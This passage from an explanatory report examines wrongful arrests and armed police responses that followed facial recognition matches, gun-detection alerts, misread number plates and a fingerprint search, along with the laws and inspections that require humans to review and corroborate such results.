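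Lipps sued the city and the lead detective for $10 million in September 2026. In their answer, reported in Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, they deny that they broke the law or that investigators relied on facial recognition alone. The city admits that its police had no written policy on the technology and provided no training of their own in its use, but argues that any fault lies with Lipps or with parties outside its control.

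### When police rely on their own comparison

Some forces defend an arrest by saying that their officers compared the pictures themselves. Three police departments in Maryland made that comparison before they charged Kimberlee Williams, whose case shows how police can receive the result of a face search without fully knowing that it came from one.

In December 2019 and January 2020, a woman made fraudulent withdrawals from banks in three Maryland counties. A bank investigator posted pictures of her on CrimeDex, an online network for police and company investigators, and another user replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. The bank investigator told Montgomery County police that facial recognition software had suggested Williams. He wrote to police in the other two counties that the woman "was recognized" as Williams from the Montgomery case, without mentioning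 the software, according to The Washington Post's *‘That wasn’t me’*. Police there could easily have mistaken the result of one unexplained search for another department's finding.

All three departments compared photographs and charged her. Two also cited her past convictions for cheque fraud. Those convictions were weaker evidence than they appeared, because the bank investigator's message indicates that the identification came from arrest photographs, and everyone in such a gallery has been arrested before. Her record may also have swayed the officers who compared the faces, as a criminal record swayed participants in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment.

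No officer reported checking where Williams had been. Yu and Wessler of the ACLU note that social media posts tagged with her location would have placed her in Oklahoma, and that police never investigated a name on one of the fraudulent cheques. Williams spent six months in jail in 2021. Montgomery County police had not mentioned facial recognition when they applied for charges, and she did not learn of the search for years. Anne Arundel County's police told the newspaper that they corroborate outside tips before they seek charges and that a judicial officer reviews every application. The other two departments did not answer the newspaper's questions.

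Alvi Choudhury's case in England depended on a similar visual check. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that police arrested him at home in Southampton for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. The search had matched the burglar with a custody photograph of Choudhury from 2021. Police had the photograph only because they had arrested him after somebody attacked him on a night out, and they had released him without further action. He says the burglar looked about ten years younger and had no beard. He offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but police held him for nearly ten hours.

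Thames Valley Police apologised for his distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful, saying that officers based it on their "own visual assessment" after the match. That assessment reviewed the match but did not corroborate it. The officers already knew the software's result, which could have biased them as the labels did in the face-matching experiments.

The force also told Choudhury that bias in the software might have caused the arrest. Research for the Home Office found that, at certain settings, the national system produced false positives for 4 percent of Asian faces and 0.04 percent of white ones. Those figures can't establish why the system picked Choudhury, but they mean that officers have more wrong candidates to reject when the suspect is Asian.

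Choudhury says the officers who came to interview him had already seen from the footage and his picture that he was not the burglar. If he is right, a competent comparison before the arrest would have ruled him out. In *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, his solicitor, Gould, also criticises the original reviewers for not allowing for the age of the photograph.

In several American cases, the most obvious differences between the suspect and the person arrested were outside the face. Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect, and Michael Oliver, arrested in Detroit in 2019, had tattoos covering both arms. A reviewer can't notice such differences from two cropped faces, but might by watching the whole video and reading the suspect's recorded height.

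A mistaken stop beside a live camera is usually much shorter than these detentions, but it can still lead to a long dispute. Shaun Thompson, whom London officers stopped in February 2024, challenged the Metropolitan Police in court, and the force won the judicial review. Winning such a case over the use of the cameras does not mean that a force's officers never stop the wrong people.

### Where each check failed

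Most of these arrests involved several mistakes. The table lists the most distinctive mistake in each of the main cases and a reason for doubt that police had or could have found.

| Step that failed | Person arrested | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing from the candidate list | Robert Williams | The software ranked eight people above him |
| Preparing the line-up | Porcha Woodruff | The victim did not describe a pregnant woman |
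| Giving the judge the evidence against the match | Robert Dillon | The suspect was a regular customer 300 miles from Dillon's home |
| Checking where the suspect had been | Jalil Richardson | Time cards from his job |
| Checking which picture the search had used | Angela Lipps | The photograph came from a fake card |
| Checking who had sent the picture | Supermarket manager | The sender could have copied the photographs |
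| Telling other police how the name arose | Kimberlee Williams | Posts that placed her in Oklahoma |

Simply checking where the suspect had been would have raised serious doubts in at least four of the seven cases, those of Dillon, Richardson, Lipps and Kimberlee Williams, who all lived hundreds of miles from the crime. Distance alone does not clear anyone, since criminals travel, but it makes the check more worthwhile. The distances also suggest how the errors arise. A search of a statewide or national gallery can return a lookalike from anywhere, whereas a detective who relies on local informants rarely identifies a stranger in another state.

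### Why 15 arrests is a minimum

The ACLU had counted 14 arrests by April 2026, and Richardson's brought the total to 15. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, put the number at 16 or more that September, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?*. The ACLU's list does not include the supermarket manager or Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for cheque fraud in 2024.

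Prosecutors dropped the charges against Osorio after he showed that he was not at the bank. In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit against the detective. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge saw "good reason" to think that a fuller account of how the detective identified Osorio would have prevented the warrant. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling only allows the case to continue.

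Wrongful arrests can take a long time to become public. The ACLU's complaint gives the month of the arrest and the month of the first public report for 12 of the people on its list. Half of these cases became public within about nine months, but four took more than a year, and Kimberlee Williams's took almost five years. Some wrongful arrests from 2025 and 2026 have therefore probably not become public yet.

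Other cases may never become known. A suspect can't complain about a search that nobody told him about, and Wessler says that police sometimes deliberately avoid recording their use of the technology. The known cases also over-represent people with strong alibis. An innocent man who spent the evening at home alone may be unable to prove that the match was wrong, and if he pleads guilty, the search will be recorded as successful. Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested over a $50 drug sale in 2015, maintained that the software had picked the wrong man, but he could not get enough information about the search to challenge it.

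In other cases, the role of the software is uncertain. Police in Minnesota held 19-year-old Kylese Perryman for five days in 2021 over robberies he did not commit. A prosecutor reportedly said analysts with facial recognition software had identified him, but the county later said the images were too unclear for the software. His lawyers could not tell whether the analysts or a detective had made the mistake, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *ACLU files suit over detention following faulty identification* (2023).

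These cases do not show how often searches lead to wrongful arrests, because no American agency publishes nationwide counts of searches and the arrests that followed them. A growing list of cases also does not mean that the problem is getting worse, because a running total can only rise. When sorted by date of arrest, the ACLU's cases number between one and three a year from 2019 to 2025. Because cases are reported after a delay and there is no count of searches, the true rate could have risen or fallen.

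Most of the people on the list are Black, according to Yu and Wessler. One likely reason is that false match rates are higher for people of colour. Who appears in police photograph collections and which crimes police investigate with face searches may also contribute. Fifteen cases are too few to separate these causes.

Line-ups present a similar problem. In more than half of the 15 cases, a witness wrongly picked the person whom the software had found. These cases show that a line-up can fail to protect an innocent suspect, as the Notre Dame experiment would predict, but not how often this happens, because a suspect whom the witness rejects may never be arrested and so never be counted. The 15 cases also exclude those in which a reviewer looked at a candidate list and correctly decided that nobody on it was the offender.

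## Cases involving weapons alerts, number plates, shops, fingerprints and aircraft

Most of the wrongful arrests that followed a face search began when somebody accepted a lookalike as a match. With other kinds of alert, police may draw their guns on an innocent person even after reviewers judge the alert correctly, as happened outside a school in Maryland.

### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

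On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen and three friends were waiting for a lift home after football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. Allen had a packet of Doritos. Software from the company Omnilert, which was monitoring the school's security cameras, sent an alert that he might be holding a gun.

According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained safety staff in the district's central office review each alert and either validate or cancel it. They call the police only about the alerts they validate. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for their information.

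| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert sent the alert |
| 7.05–7.06 pm | Two school safety officials and a county police officer who works with schools reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7.17 pm | The principal reported the alert to the school's own police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours |
| 7.23 pm | The first patrol officer arrived |

The central office reached the right answer in about two minutes. Police still arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation, pointed guns at Allen and handcuffed him. He later said, "The first thing I was wondering was, was I about to die?" (Tsui and Sottile, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*).

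Maryland's inspector general for education looked into how the principal had missed the cancellation, and The Banner, a Maryland news organisation, reported the findings. The alert reached her as a text message with a link to the video, which she paused to enlarge the image. The inspector general noted that someone zooming in on a phone screen could overlook a cancellation that arrives as another text. The principal said she had tried to contact the safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the school grounds.

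In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, the four students claim instead that she overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. No court has ruled on this claim. The district needs a better way to display cancellations if she never saw this one, or a rule about who has the final say if she saw it and disagreed. Even with such a rule, it could hardly forbid a principal who thinks she sees a gun from calling the police.

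### Who looked at the picture

The students' complaint adds an earlier review to the official timeline. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports their claim that Omnilert's monitoring team checked the image and approved the alert before sending it to the school district and the police. If so, the company's reviewers thought the object could be a gun. The principal was also worried enough by the same scene to report it, while the three people in the central office recognised a packet of crisps.

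The picture may therefore have been hard to judge, which weakens another of the students' arguments, that the patrol officers had the picture and did not look at it before drawing their guns. A lawyer for the students told Kelleher, in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, that all the officers had photographs of one of the boys holding the packet. The officers should have looked, but they might have seen what the principal saw. They needed to be told that three people had already rejected the alert.

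The police department already had this information. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department, and a police officer had helped to cancel it. But the patrol officers were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", which left out that the suspicion came from software. As with the bank investigator's message about Kimberlee Williams, somebody had repeated an uncertain result in firmer terms.

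The district could not easily correct that report. According to the inspector general, the district loses control of alert notifications once police are involved (WMAR-2 News, *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*). A direct link between the safety office and the police dispatcher would help, because the dispatcher could check a call about a gun at a school and find that the office had cancelled an alert there a few minutes earlier.

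### Ninety percent confidence and one alert in a hundred

The software gave this alert a confidence rating of 90 percent, according to the complaint. Like a face match score, that rating is not the chance that the person on camera has a gun. According to the inspector general, the district's staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police.

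According to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, the lawsuit treats this as a finding that more than 99 percent of alerts were false positives. That goes slightly too far, because an alert may need no response even when the software has detected a real gun, such as a police officer's holstered pistol, or something that looks like one, such as a toy. One of the students' lawyers puts the county's false positives at 12 a day. That would be about 4,400 a year, which is consistent with the inspector general's "thousands".

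These figures make a strong case for human review. If the district had sent every alert straight to the police, armed officers might have gone to its schools a dozen times a day. The figures are also a reason not to send unreviewed alerts to principals, since at least 99 in 100 will not need the police. But if the gun is real, a principal who gets the alert early could use the two minutes of review to lock the doors. A district could keep that benefit by labelling the first message "unreviewed" and changing the label to "cancelled" on the same screen when staff reject the alert.

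Omnilert has changed its account of the process. It told CNN in October 2025 that the process had "functioned as intended", which was true only of the steps up to the cancellation. After the lawsuit, the company apologised to all four students and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

The company and the inspector general also explain the false alert differently. In Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun* (2025), an Omnilert spokesman blames the lighting, the colours on the packet and the way Allen was holding it. The inspector general concluded that the position and angle of Allen's hand had triggered the alert, not the packet itself. If the inspector general is right, teaching the software to recognise crisp packets would do little good, because people hold phones, keys and drinks in the same way.

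The inspector general found no racial bias in the system and noted that it analyzes moving objects without regard to race. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, disagrees. Such software can still make more mistakes with dark hands or dark clothing, so comparing false alerts across students of different skin tones would be better evidence than a description of how the system works. Davis also doubts that the principal would have called the police about white students, which a finding about the software does not address.

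### What the school district changed

A week after the incident, the district and the police announced the results of their own reviews. The district promised to add reminders about Omnilert alerts to its annual safety training and told administrators to contact its head of school safety or head of schools directly if they had concerns. The police promised to remind school officers of the procedures for after-hours calls.

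The inspector general went further and recommended that the district:

- reconsider how many people receive alerts
- have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format
- hold training twice a year for its senior staff and the county police

The district said it would adopt these recommendations and that it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025.

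The move to the app is the most promising of these changes because it addresses how the principal says she missed the message. Training is a weaker remedy, since even a well-trained principal can miss a text message while studying a video on the same phone. The district also has a poor record of documenting training. Investigators were told that administrators had been trained in person before the system went live, but could not confirm this because the district produced no attendance logs.

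In November 2026, the district said it was standing by Omnilert, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026). The district's $2.6 million contract with the company ends in 2027. The students want a court to stop the district from using the system until it improves its training and procedures. They also say police forced all four of them to their knees, handcuffed and searched them. The first news reports described the search of only one student.

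### A misread plate in San Francisco

Trained staff at Kenwood checked the alert within two minutes, but in San Francisco in March 2009, police stopped Denise Green, a 47-year-old city bus driver, late at night before anyone had made even the simplest check. A plate reader on a police car had photographed her Lexus and misread one digit, a 3, as a 7. The resulting number belonged to a GMC truck and was on the list of stolen plates.

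The photograph was too dark and blurred for the officers in the camera car to read. They asked a dispatcher to look up the number that the software had produced, and the dispatcher confirmed that it was wanted. This lookup showed only that the number was on the list, not that it was on Green's car.

The officers radioed a description to other patrols, and a sergeant found the Lexus and followed it. He stopped behind it at a red light but did not read the whole plate, assuming that the officers in the camera car had confirmed it. Several officers then pointed guns at Green, made her kneel and handcuffed her. They discovered the mistake only when they checked her plate number.

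A lower court ruled for the police, but in 2014 a federal appeals court revived Green's lawsuit. It held that a jury could find the stop unreasonable because the sergeant could have read the plate but did not. It also left a jury to decide whether the guns and handcuffs were excessive. San Francisco later agreed to pay her $495,000.

Reading the plate at the red light would have taken a few seconds. Reading a plate is also much easier than comparing two faces, because an officer needs no special talent to tell a 3 from a 7 in good light. The department expected officers to confirm a hit before a stop but had not made clear which officer should do it. The officer making the stop is the best choice, because she is the last person who can prevent it and is usually the closest to the car.

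A truck's number on a Lexus would normally suggest a mistake, but thieves also put stolen plates on other cars. An officer who believed the plate was stolen could therefore have taken the mismatch as further evidence of a crime. Only checking the number itself could show whether there had been a mistake.

### The wrong state in Aurora

In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped Brittney Gilliam, who was taking four girls aged 6 to 17 to a nail salon. The officers drew their guns, made the family lie face down in a car park and handcuffed Gilliam and two of the girls.

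The plate reader had read Gilliam's number correctly, and a vehicle with that number had been stolen, but it was a motorcycle registered in Montana. Gilliam was driving an SUV with Colorado plates. American states issue plates independently, so two vehicles from different states can have the same letters and digits. Police said the confusion was made worse because her own car had been stolen and recovered earlier that year.

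Here, an officer who carefully compared every character with the alert would still have accepted the false match unless he also checked the state. A Colorado plate can't be a stolen Montana plate, so checking the state would have cleared Gilliam even if the officers had suspected that someone had moved the stolen plate to another vehicle. Aurora agreed in 2024 to pay the family $1.9 million.

Software could have made this check before an officer saw the alert. If the camera can identify the plate's state, the system can require it to match the state of the stolen plate. If it can't, the alert can display the stolen vehicle's plate state and type in large letters so the officer knows what to look for.

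### A correct plate and the wrong conclusion

A more recent case in Colorado shows that checking a plate does little to prevent a wrong accusation when the plate was read correctly. In September 2025, a police sergeant from Columbine Valley went to Chrisanna Elser's home in Denver and accused her of stealing a $25 package from a doorstep in the nearby town of Bow Mar. Plate readers had recorded her truck in the town at about the time of the theft.

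The cameras had correctly recorded her driving through the town, but the sergeant treated this as strong evidence that she was the thief and gave her a court summons. Suppose 200 cars passed the cameras in the relevant period and the thief drove one of them. The plate record alone would give each driver a 1 in 200 chance of being the thief. Video of the theft could raise or lower that figure, but checking the plate again would not change it.

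Elser herself collected evidence that she had not stopped at the house, including her phone's location history and recordings from her truck's cameras, and the police withdrew the summons. The sergeant could have asked for this evidence before issuing the summons. As in the case of the supermarket manager whose photographs a sex offender had copied, the identification was correct but did not show who had committed the crime.

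### The wrong customer in a London supermarket

Staff can also match an alert to the wrong person. In early 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's in Elephant and Castle, south London, told a customer to leave after a facial recognition alert. The shop used a system from Facewatch, which shares watchlists of suspected offenders among retailers.

Sainsbury's said that the technology had not been at fault and that staff had approached the wrong person. The system had reportedly identified somebody else in the shop correctly, but staff picked out an innocent man when they went to find that person. If that match was correct, a second reviewer would not have prevented the mistake.

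After a face recognition alert in a busy shop, the listed person may have moved to another aisle by the time a guard arrives, and the guard may remember little more than a coat, an approximate age or a skin colour. The best safeguard is for the guard to take the pictures along and compare them with the customer before speaking to him. A two-person rule like the one in New Zealand's supermarkets does not replace this step if both employees judge only the pictures.

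The shop could still record the alert as correct even if its staff approached the wrong person. It can count such mistakes only if it records both whom the system identified and whom staff approached.

The customer had little chance to defend himself at the time. Showing identification in a shop may not help, because the watchlist may contain only a face. The customer said he had to send Facewatch his photograph and a copy of his passport to find out he was not on its list. An innocent person who does not trust the company with those documents may have no quick way to clear his name.

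### Three FBI examiners and one fingerprint

A better look would have taken a few seconds in the supermarket and traffic light cases. The FBI spent much longer on the fingerprint that led to Brandon Mayfield's arrest, and its most experienced examiners compared the prints.

After bombs killed 191 people on trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag that contained detonators and sent a digital image of it to the FBI. The FBI searched a database of prints from more than 40 million people, and the software returned 20 candidates. The fourth was Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon, whose prints were on file partly because he had served in the army.

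One examiner identified the print as his, a second verified the identification and a unit chief confirmed it. The US Justice Department's inspector general investigated the mistake and found, in a 2006 report, that the two prints were unusually similar and that the size of the database had made such a close lookalike more likely.

The inspector general found that the examiners, besides being misled by the similarity of the prints, had reasoned backwards. Once they had found some real points of agreement, they began to see details in the blurred Madrid print that were clear only in Mayfield's. They also relied on tiny features that the image was too poor to show reliably, and dismissed a part of the print that did not match by assuming that a different touch had left it.

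An examiner can guard against this by marking the details in the crime-scene print before looking at any candidate. Stewart and Kukucka recommend the equivalent sequential method for faces.

The verification was weak because the second examiner knew the first had already made an identification. In the experiments with fingerprint candidate lists and labelled faces, suggestions with much less authority influenced people's answers. A reviewer told of a match by a respected colleague has a further reason to agree, because disagreeing means accusing that colleague of a serious error.

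In April, Spanish police told the FBI that their own comparison had been negative. The FBI's laboratory defended its conclusion and sent one of its staff to Madrid to explain it, instead of starting again with new examiners. Agents had found no record that Mayfield had recently left the country, and his passport had expired, but they suggested that he might have travelled under a false name.

That explanation was possible, but accepting it meant treating evidence against the match as evidence of a more careful conspiracy. The lack of a travel record should have made the identification less likely, just as finding nothing in the number-plate records should have weakened the case against Robert Dillon. Searching for corroboration cannot clear anyone if investigators explain away every result that does not fit.

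FBI agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May, 48 days after the identification, and he spent two weeks in custody. A court-appointed examiner, who worked for neither the FBI nor the prosecution but knew the FBI's conclusion, agreed that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, Spanish police announced that they had matched it to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The FBI withdrew its identification, and the US government later apologised to Mayfield and paid him $2 million.

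The inspector general found that Mayfield's religion had not caused the original mistake, because the examiners did not know then that he was a Muslim. But his religion, and his work as a lawyer for a man convicted of terrorism offences, may have made the laboratory slower to reconsider after the Spanish police objected. The FBI laboratory has since introduced blind verification for some comparisons.

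### One minute to identify an aircraft

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the crews of American Patriot missile batteries had far less time than the FBI's examiners. A Patriot battery uses radar to detect aircraft and incoming missiles, and its computer classifies each object from features such as speed and flight path. The computer can recommend that the crew fire, or it can fire by itself in automatic mode.

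On the night of 22 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing its two crew members. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew believed the missile was coming for them and fired in self-defence. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misidentified the plane as a ballistic missile.

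In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry into the Tornado. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They queried the aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery was also waiting for some of its communications equipment, so the crew lacked the fuller picture of the airspace that other units had.

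The missing equipment limited the crew's ability to check the computer more than the shortage of time did. They could have watched the symbol on the screen for the whole minute and learned only that the computer still classified the object as a missile. Data from another radar, or a list of aircraft due to return by that route, would have been independent evidence. A crew with a working data link might have been able to consult it within the minute.

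The board also found that the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was too broad, because it covered weapons from all over the world instead of only those that Iraq might have. The crew's training was also too broad, concentrating on general threats and giving too little attention to false alarms. According to the board, if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

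Waiting is easy to recommend in hindsight, but if the missile had been real, a delay might have killed the crew. That risk has to be weighed against the number of friendly aircraft in the sky. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties during the main phase of the war, while Patriot units had faced nine ballistic missile attacks. If the system had wrongly classified 1 sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks, so almost a third of its warnings would have been wrong.

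The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot system was largely automatic and that crews learned to trust its software. It considered this design reasonable for a heavy missile attack, in which people could not react quickly enough. In Iraq, there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft, so that trust became dangerous. The board recommended more human oversight and control. Crews would also need better information to use that control well, because an operator who must approve each shot but sees only the computer's classification will usually approve it.

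### How much time each check had

Only the Patriot crews were short of time. At Kenwood, 11 minutes passed between the cancellation and the principal's call. The San Francisco sergeant waited behind Green's car at a red light, and the FBI had almost seven weeks between identifying Mayfield and arresting him. More time would have helped in these three cases only if somebody had used it differently.

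The remedies therefore have little in common. A school district has to make sure a cancellation reaches everyone who received the alert. A police force has to tell the officer who stops a car that reading the plate is her job, and a shop has to make its staff compare the picture with the customer in front of them. A fingerprint laboratory has to hide the first examiner's answer from the second. An air-defence unit has to do most of its checking in advance, by narrowing what the computer counts as a missile and connecting the crew to other sources of information.

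More accurate software would have helped Green, because the camera misread her plate, but it would not have helped the customer in Sainsbury's if the alert was correct. Better training in comparing images would have done little for either of them. Mayfield's case depended most directly on such a comparison, and the people who got it wrong were already among the best-trained in the world.

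## What rules require of the people who check, and what inspections found

Lawmakers, courts and police forces have turned some of these remedies into written rules, nearly all of them about facial recognition. The table shows whether each of the main rules requires review, corroboration or both.

| Rule | Review | Corroboration |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Two trained people, though police and border staff may be exempt | Police may not act on the result alone |
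| UK police guidance | An operator judges the match | A match is only a lead |
| Maryland law, 2024 | A trained person checks the result | Independent evidence for probable cause |
| Indiana law, 2025 | None | Other evidence before a line-up |
| Detroit settlement, 2024 | Two examiners and a supervisor | Independent evidence before a line-up and again before an arrest |

Some organisations require neither and only send their staff on a course, or did not do even that until an inspector asked.

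### Federal searches before training was compulsory

GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) examined seven US law enforcement agencies, including the FBI, that used outside services to search billions of photographs. All seven began using these services without requiring facial recognition training. The six with usable records ran about 60,000 searches in total before they had such a requirement. Some staff took courses anyway, so trained people may have run some of those searches. But at the FBI, only 10 of the 196 staff who had used one service had completed facial recognition training. FBI officials had told the bureau's own ethics and privacy reviewers that certain staff must take it, when in practice the bureau only recommended it.

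GAO made ten recommendations and had closed seven by January 2026. The FBI made training mandatory in December 2023. Since June 2024, Immigration and Customs Enforcement has given accounts for its service only to trained staff, and it reviews the list of account holders every year. Customs and Border Protection let its two services expire and told staff to stop using similar ones. The three recommendations still open concern privacy requirements.

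Refusing an account to anyone who has not taken the course is a stronger control than a written order because no supervisor has to remember to enforce it. GAO closed the FBI recommendation based on the new directive, and its follow-up includes no new count to compare with the 10 in 196.

Even if all staff attended the training, that would be little evidence of their accuracy. The customs agency's new course covers the analysis of facial features, a skill that the half-day class tested by Towler and colleagues failed to improve. An agency would learn more by testing its staff before opening their accounts.

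### Nine hundred alerts from one photograph

Few American shops have had to follow a specific rule on who checks an alert. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023, it relied on its general power over unfair business practices. Its complaint concerned hundreds of shops where, between 2012 and 2020, software compared customers with pictures of people the company suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. Employees who received alerts followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police.

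The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's facial recognition system had produced thousands of false matches. According to the complaint, the company did not test the system's accuracy, keep poor pictures out of the gallery, train employees properly or track how often the alerts were wrong.

In one episode, a single stored picture set off more than 900 alerts in five days at more than 130 shops across the country. It was clear from the totals alone that most of these alerts were false, because one shoplifter could not visit that many shops in five days. An employee could see only the alerts in her own shop, so catching this error depended more on head office checking the totals than on better training for employees.

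Rite Aid settled the case but disputed the allegations. It said they concerned a pilot that ran in a limited number of shops and had ended more than three years earlier. The FTC's order barred the company from using facial recognition for security for five years and required testing, training and monitoring of any later system. Rite Aid closed its last shops in 2025, so those safeguards will never be tested there.

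### Two people under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires more of the check itself. Its rules for "high-risk" systems cover remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for instance by live scanning or by searching with a still from a security camera. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a supplier must design such a system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says the second check is needed because a wrong match can have serious consequences.

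Awareness is the weaker of the two safeguards, as the experiments with labelled faces suggest.

The two-person rule is a form of review, so a close lookalike may fool both people. How much the second person adds depends on what "separately" means in practice. If she can see her colleague's verdict, she is in the same position as the second FBI examiner in the Mayfield case. A supplier could build in blind verification, but Article 14 does not expressly require it.

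EU or national law may also exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from the two-person rule if it treats the rule as disproportionate. A border guard with a long queue has a reasonable case for exemption, but a detective who will spend weeks preparing a warrant, and whose mistakes can put people in jail, does not. The rules of the Western Australian trial show that even live scanning leaves time for two checks.

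The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of organisations that use these systems. They must assign oversight to trained people and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Police must record every search after a crime in the case file and report on their use of the technology each year, which would produce some of the figures British forces lack. Police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect, presumably including an arrest, "based solely" on the result of such a search.

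That protection depends on what "solely" means. An officer looked at the two pictures before Alvi Choudhury was arrested. If that counts as something more than the software's output, such an arrest would comply with Article 26. Otherwise, the article requires corroboration.

Article 26 also requires police who search for a particular suspect to obtain approval from a judge or another authority within 48 hours. It exempts the initial identification of a potential suspect based on facts directly linked to the offence. Most of the wrongful arrests in the United States began with this kind of initial identification.

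No record of compliance exists yet. The EU has postponed these requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The delay covers biometrics, and some systems already on the market may also get a grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

### When a match is only a lead

Many police forces already have a rule much like the one in Article 26, usually a warning that a match is only a lead. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) compared such policies with what officers did. Reporters identified 75 American departments that used facial recognition, and 40 of them supplied records of cases that had led to arrests. The records from 17 departments were not detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the remaining 23 had arrested people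 without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies.

Fifteen of the 23 departments with adequate records, or 65 percent, made at least one arrest that broke the rules. The share of arrests that broke the rules may be different, because a single one was enough to count a department. Among all 40 departments that supplied records, the share that made such an arrest could be anywhere from 38 to 80 percent, depending on what happened in the 17 with thin records. Even if none of the other departments among the 75 made one, the share would be one in five.

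St Louis's policy called facial recognition results "nonscientific" and barred officers from basing any decision on them alone. After two men beat a security guard on a railway platform in 2020, a detective ran a facial recognition search on a still image of one attacker, whose hood and surgical mask partly hid his face. The detective picked Christopher Gatlin from the results. Officers then showed six photographs, including Gatlin's, to the guard, who had repeatedly said that a brain injury from the attack had left him with almost no memory of it.

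The victim first put Gatlin's photograph on the discard pile and pointed to another man. When he wavered, a detective encouraged him to picture both men in a stocking cap, and he chose Gatlin. This gave police an apparent witness identification in addition to the automated match. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release.

A lead-only policy also gives officers no instructions about evidence against the match. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks for robbery in 2019 although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else. In Maryland, police got Alonzo Sawyer's probation officer to confirm that Sawyer was the man who had attacked a bus driver. That statement would have looked like corroboration in a case file, but the probation officer retracted it and apologised after Sawyer's wife drove 90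 miles to confront him. The Washington Post reports that police had pressured him into making the identification.

In England and Wales, the College of Policing's guidance also treats matches as "investigative leads only", according to Gould, Choudhury's solicitor. He argues that officers ignored the guidance when they arrested Choudhury. He also quotes the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee local forces, which concluded from tests of the national search system that police had started using it "without adequate safeguards".

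The UK government has since set out a plan for guardrails and oversight. A new law would do little for the next person in Choudhury's position unless it made clear that looking at the pictures again is not enough to confirm an identification.

### What counts as other evidence

Under a 2024 Maryland law, the Maryland General Assembly's *Ch. 808*, a facial recognition search result may support probable cause or a positive identification only alongside "additional, independently obtained evidence". Security Sales & Integration's *Inside Maryland’s Regulations for Facial Recognition Technology* reports that a trained person must also review the result independently, and that police may not tell a witness that someone in a line-up was selected by facial recognition.

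The law's effect depends on whether a line-up counts as independent evidence. The ACLU of Maryland asked the state police to state in their model policy that it does not, arguing that general warnings do not work. In most of the known wrongful arrests, it wrote, police had received such a warning. Government Technology reports that the published policy did not include this clarification.

Without it, an officer can show a judge a match and a line-up as two pieces of evidence, although the Notre Dame experiment suggests that the line-up adds little to the match when the gallery is large.

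In Indiana, police who have used facial recognition to identify a suspect may not hold a line-up unless other evidence supports a belief that he committed the crime, according to Counsel Stack's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2026), a page in a legal database. The law took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025), though Argueta and colleagues give the date as 2026. They think such a law might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests.

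This section of the law would probably have blocked the line-up in Robert Dillon's case, where police had little besides the match, but it covers only line-ups. An officer who compares the photographs himself and applies directly for a warrant does not break it, although he has even less evidence than one who consults a witness. Maryland's rule would prohibit this because it applies at the warrant stage. A state that adopted both provisions would leave officers fewer ways to avoid them.

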